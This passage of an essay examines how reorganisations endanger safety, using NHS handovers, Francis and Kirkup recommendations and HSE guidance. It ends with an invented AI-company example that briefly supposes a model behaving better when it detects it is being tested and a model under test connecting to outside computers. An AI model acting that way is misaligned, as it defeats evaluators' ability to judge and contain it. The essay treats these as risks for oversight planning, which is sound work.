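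In *Maintaining and improving quality during the transition* (2011), the National Quality Board admitted that there was "relatively little evidence" on how large reorganisations affect care. It drew on Fulop's study of the London mergers and on research into shift changes, when one set of doctors hands patients over to another. It cited the case of a 59-year-old man who went to an emergency department with "panic attacks". Thirty-two doctors assessed him, and they failed to diagnose his underlying illness partly because of the repeated handovers. Ways to make shift changes safer include a written summary, a conversation in which the incoming team asks questions, and a delay to the handover if the situation is unstable.

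Each primary care trust and strategic health authority had to write a "Legacy Document" for its successors. It covered local services, finances, staff and quality of care, and listed risks and the contact details of people who knew the history. That history mattered because a hospital trust with a healthy surplus might have had years of deficits or five changes of leadership in five years. Groups of primary care trusts had until 30 June 2011 to produce a first version, and strategic health authorities until 31 October. The old bodies also had to tackle long-standing problems with care before handing over, which was a lot to ask of organisations that were losing staff.

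The rules were first tried when strategic health authorities and primary care trusts grouped into clusters. Cumming and the NHS medical director, Bruce Keogh, led visits to see how the handovers had gone. They concluded in the National Quality Board's *How to* (2012) that the conversations had been more valuable than the documents. The documents had plenty of information about acute hospitals but needed more about GPs, mental health and screening programmes. Some relied on links to websites that would close with the organisations. The new guide, for the final handover in April 2013, would have dealt with several of the weaknesses in the West Midlands handover.

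| Weakness in 2006 | What the 2012 guide required |
|---|---|
| Bower knew of no formal handover meetings | Senior teams had to meet, and the guide suggested allowing at least half a day |
| One of the two clinical handover documents seems to have been an unfinished draft | The medical and nursing directors had to sign the document, and the board had to approve it in public |
| The new medical director apparently never received other documents | The new body had to look for gaps and fill them |
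| Nobody had settled who would act on outside reviews of care | The old body had to list its functions and who would receive each, and flag any without a recipient |

The guide also required chief executives who ran both the old body and the new one to hand over to the new board, not just to themselves. The old body remained accountable until 1 April 2013, even if it had already passed on its information.

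Experienced managers often suspect that a ward is in trouble before they can prove it, and these suspicions were harder to hand over because publishing them might defame somebody. The National Quality Board advised managers to pass on unproven concerns in person and to keep a note of the topics without recording every word. This was sensible, but it meant that whoever took over after the next reorganisation would find very little in writing about some of the most useful warnings.

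### What happened in 2013

The new organisations took up some of this work. In November 2012 the NHS Commissioning Board (2012), as NHS England was then called, discussed its part in maintaining quality under the National Quality Board's model. The National Quality Board had promised to explain by summer 2011 how the new system would detect and respond to serious failures, but NHS England's *Maintaining and improving quality in the new health system* (2012) announced a report on this in August 2012, less than eight months before the new system began.

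A handover document can record what the old body knew, but the new organisations still have to agree how to divide the work. In the immunisation programme, every task had a new owner on paper, yet staff were still unsure who did what.

### The Francis and Kirkup recommendations

In February 2013, Francis recommended that ministers publish an assessment of the risks before any major structural change, but this came too late for the 2012 Act. According to HFMA's *After Francis*, the government accepted 204 of his 290 recommendations in full, 57 in principle and 20 in part, and rejected nine. He had also asked all health care organisations to review their progress every year. Many did at least once, but Francis wrote in *Expert Report of Sir Robert Francis KC* (2024) that the reviews had "effectively petered out".

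Two of Kirkup's 44 recommendations in 2015 were about organisational change. In recommendation 36, Kirkup asked the Department of Health to review how it assessed the impact of new policies, so that it would identify their risks and the time and resources they needed. In recommendation 37, he asked for "an explicit protocol" for transferring responsibilities. It had to keep paper and electronic records safe and define clearly how responsibility and accountability would pass from one body to another.

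The UK government's *Learning not blaming* (2015) accepted the first of these in principle and the second outright. But its reply on the protocol did not promise to write anything new. It mostly described what already existed, including protocols from the 2012 changes and 2011 guidance on records, and quoted the National Audit Office's praise for how the department had managed those changes. A year after his report, Kirkup told HSJ that he had seen progress on only 10 of 26 recommendations.

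In *NHS*, Dorries (2020), the health minister, answered a parliamentary question about what the department had done about the protocol. She did not name a protocol, but mentioned support for joining up local services, stronger regional oversight and the NHS's long-term plan. She said NHS England and NHS Improvement were responsible for managing the risks of changes such as mergers. NHS England has since absorbed NHS Improvement, and the government is now abolishing NHS England.

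### What happened in 2025

On 4 March 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) told the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital that there had been "a failure to learn from past incidents". Nine days later Starmer announced the abolition of NHS England.

Most of the impact assessments that the Department of Health and Social Care published in May 2026 compared the government's plan only with making no changes. The department assumed the benefits would outweigh the costs but called this uncertain, because much depended on later decisions. It acknowledged that the number of changes created short-term risks for the local boards, and offered them guidance and support.

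Parliament could debate these assessments, which is part of what Francis wanted, but they came too late to inform the original decision. Some boards, for example, cut their special needs teams, which an early check could have caught. If each of these boards had listed its legal duties and who would carry them out after the cuts, it would have found a duty with nobody left to do it.

### The rules for hazardous industries

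In 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford killed five employees while a vessel containing unstable sludge was being cleaned. The company had recently reorganised, and inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager had arranged the cleaning. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, cited the case in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003). HSE had found that companies often analysed changes to their organisation less thoroughly than changes to their equipment.

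HSE recommends that a company do the following:

1. List everyone the change affects, their tasks and the skills these require, including occasional jobs such as responding to an emergency.
2. Match each task to someone in the new organisation and look for any that are missing.
3. Add up each person's new workload, and check that they have the skills and training.
4. Test the new arrangement against realistic emergencies.
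5. Decide in advance what has to be in place before the change can go ahead.
6. Monitor the effects, review them later, and reverse the change if it proves dangerous.

HSE also distinguishes the risks of the new structure from the risks of moving to it. A well-designed team can still have an accident in its first month because half its members are in training. Work usually increases during a transition, even if the company aims to employ fewer people. HSE therefore advises against cutting staff before the safety measures are ready, but the NHS boards had to choose which staff to keep before they knew their future role.

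The guidance is not compulsory, but following it is one way for a company to meet its general legal duties. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* still describes it as core guidance for sites with major accident hazards, and adds that an organisation can change without being reorganised, for example as its workforce ages. Maidstone had this problem when its leading infection control nurse fell ill and retired.

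Nuclear sites have stricter rules. Condition 36 of their licences, as HSE quoted it in 2003, required them to control any change to their structure or resources "which may affect safety". They had to submit the most significant changes to the regulator, with evidence that they would control the risks during and after the change, and get its agreement before going ahead. They also had to keep an up-to-date register of who did what.

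### An invented example: splitting a review team

In this invented example, an AI company has twelve people who review its models and products for safety. It plans to move seven to its research department and five to its product department.

The head of the team asks each member separately what they do and who they think will do it after the move. Their answers produce this list of eight duties.

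| Duty | Full-time staff needed | Owner after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 3 | Research |
| Testing whether models stay within their limits | 2 | Research |
| Watching test runs as they happen | 2 | Research |
| Reviewing new product features | 2 | Product |
| Looking into safety warnings from staff | 1 | Both |
| Approving releases | 0.5 | Both |
| Making sure engineers fix problems found in earlier reviews | 1 | Nobody |
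| Checking that outside testers' systems are cut off from the internet | 0.5 | Nobody |

The two duties without an owner had never been in anyone's job description. One reviewer had started keeping a list of unfinished repairs because nobody else did, and another checked the outside testers' systems because she used to work in computer security. Under the company's plan, Research would test models and Product would review products, so neither department expected to take on these duties.

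Duties with two owners can be just as dangerous. If an engineer sends a warning to both departments, each may assume that the other is investigating. If both can approve a release, a manager in a hurry can ask whichever is more likely to agree. The company therefore gives each duty to one person. The old team's head, who is moving to Product, will approve releases but answer to the chief executive for those decisions. Before approving a release, the head must get a written opinion from Research.

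The next step is to compare each team's workload with its staff. Research will have seven people and enough work for all seven. Product will have five people but only enough work for two, so it could take on the other four duties, which need three people. But the former security specialist is moving to Research, and nobody in Product can do her checks, so Research keeps them. In return, Product lends Research someone half-time to help watch test runs, once that person has had some training. This leaves no spare time in either team.

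The transition then takes up more time. If each of the twelve reviewers spends one day a week on training and handovers, the company loses the work of 2.4 people for two months. Unless it delays a release, borrows staff or makes the move in stages, the reviewers will have to do twelve people's work in the time of fewer than ten.

The head also works through an imagined emergency in which a model under test starts connecting to another company's computers at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. Someone in Research sees the alert, but the only person authorised to stop the test has moved to Product and is no longer on call. This problem did not show up in the list of duties, because watching test runs had a clear owner. The company therefore gives whoever is on duty the authority to stop a test.

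Three pieces of work will still be unfinished on the day of the move. Two reviewers who are going to different departments are halfway through testing a model. One suspects that the model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested, but she has not confirmed this or written it down. The company delays both moves until the reviewers finish. The team also approved a feature on condition that Product fix it, and Product has two weeks left. The company adds the fix to the list of repairs and names an owner for it. An engineer who sent a warning a month ago has had no reply, so the person taking over her case writes to tell her that they now have it.

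The company sets 1 June as the transfer date, and the old team's head remains responsible for every duty until then. The company will postpone the transfer if any duty lacks an owner or a new owner has not yet done the job under supervision. From March it records how long each review takes, how many planned tests the reviewers drop and how many warnings go unanswered. It compares these figures with new ones in December and again the following June, because HSE warns that the effects may take six months to a year to appear. It also records the number of releases, since a busier schedule could make reviews worse even if the transfer went well.

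None of this would have helped much at OpenAI if executives did put the launch schedule ahead of the employees' warning about monitoring. A list of duties also leaves out any job that nobody has thought of, so if nobody at the invented company had ever checked the outside testers' systems, the interviews would probably not have revealed the gap.

### Whether assessments prevent harm

HSE and the National Quality Board had sensible reasons for their advice but little direct evidence that it works. HSE acknowledged in 2003 that no robust, generally accepted methods existed for making organisational change safe. The fire at Hickson & Welch shows how a reorganisation can contribute to deaths, but not how many deaths a better plan would prevent. The National Quality Board's research on shift changes is about individual patients. A doctor given bad information about a patient usually finds out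 much sooner than a regional authority that knows too little about a hospital.

In the 2013 handovers, the old bodies had to produce documents in a similar format by the same date, and some presumably did it better than others. Researchers could have tested whether this mattered by rating the documents and then checking how long the new bodies took to act on problems their predecessors already knew about. They would have needed to control for how well run the old bodies were, because well-run organisations probably write better documents and also leave fewer problems behind.

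The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change*, published in March 2020, gives industry further advice and also covers changes that follow from new technology. Its publication suggests that people who run dangerous sites still find such assessments useful, though they may also want to satisfy their regulators.

A common objection is that the assessments turn into paperwork. The National Quality Board shared this worry. In 2012 it reminded managers that the handover process was only a means to an end, that too much information was as unhelpful as too little, and that the documents were not for recording the old body's achievements.

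This need not take much time. In the invented example, twelve half-day interviews, a week to compile the results and a half-day meeting of 14 people would take 18 working days in total, or 7.5% of the team's working time in a month. A company that reorganises often could save time by keeping an up-to-date register of duties, as HSE recommends for large organisations.

A bigger problem arises if managers carry out the assessment after they have made up their minds, because they will then tend to describe the risks as manageable, whatever they find. HSE suggests asking independent experts to challenge the plan, and the nuclear rules went further by giving an outside regulator the power to withhold its agreement. A company without such a regulator could at least count how often an assessment has led it to change or delay a plan. If it has done twenty assessments without changing or delaying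 any plan, its managers are probably treating them as a formality.
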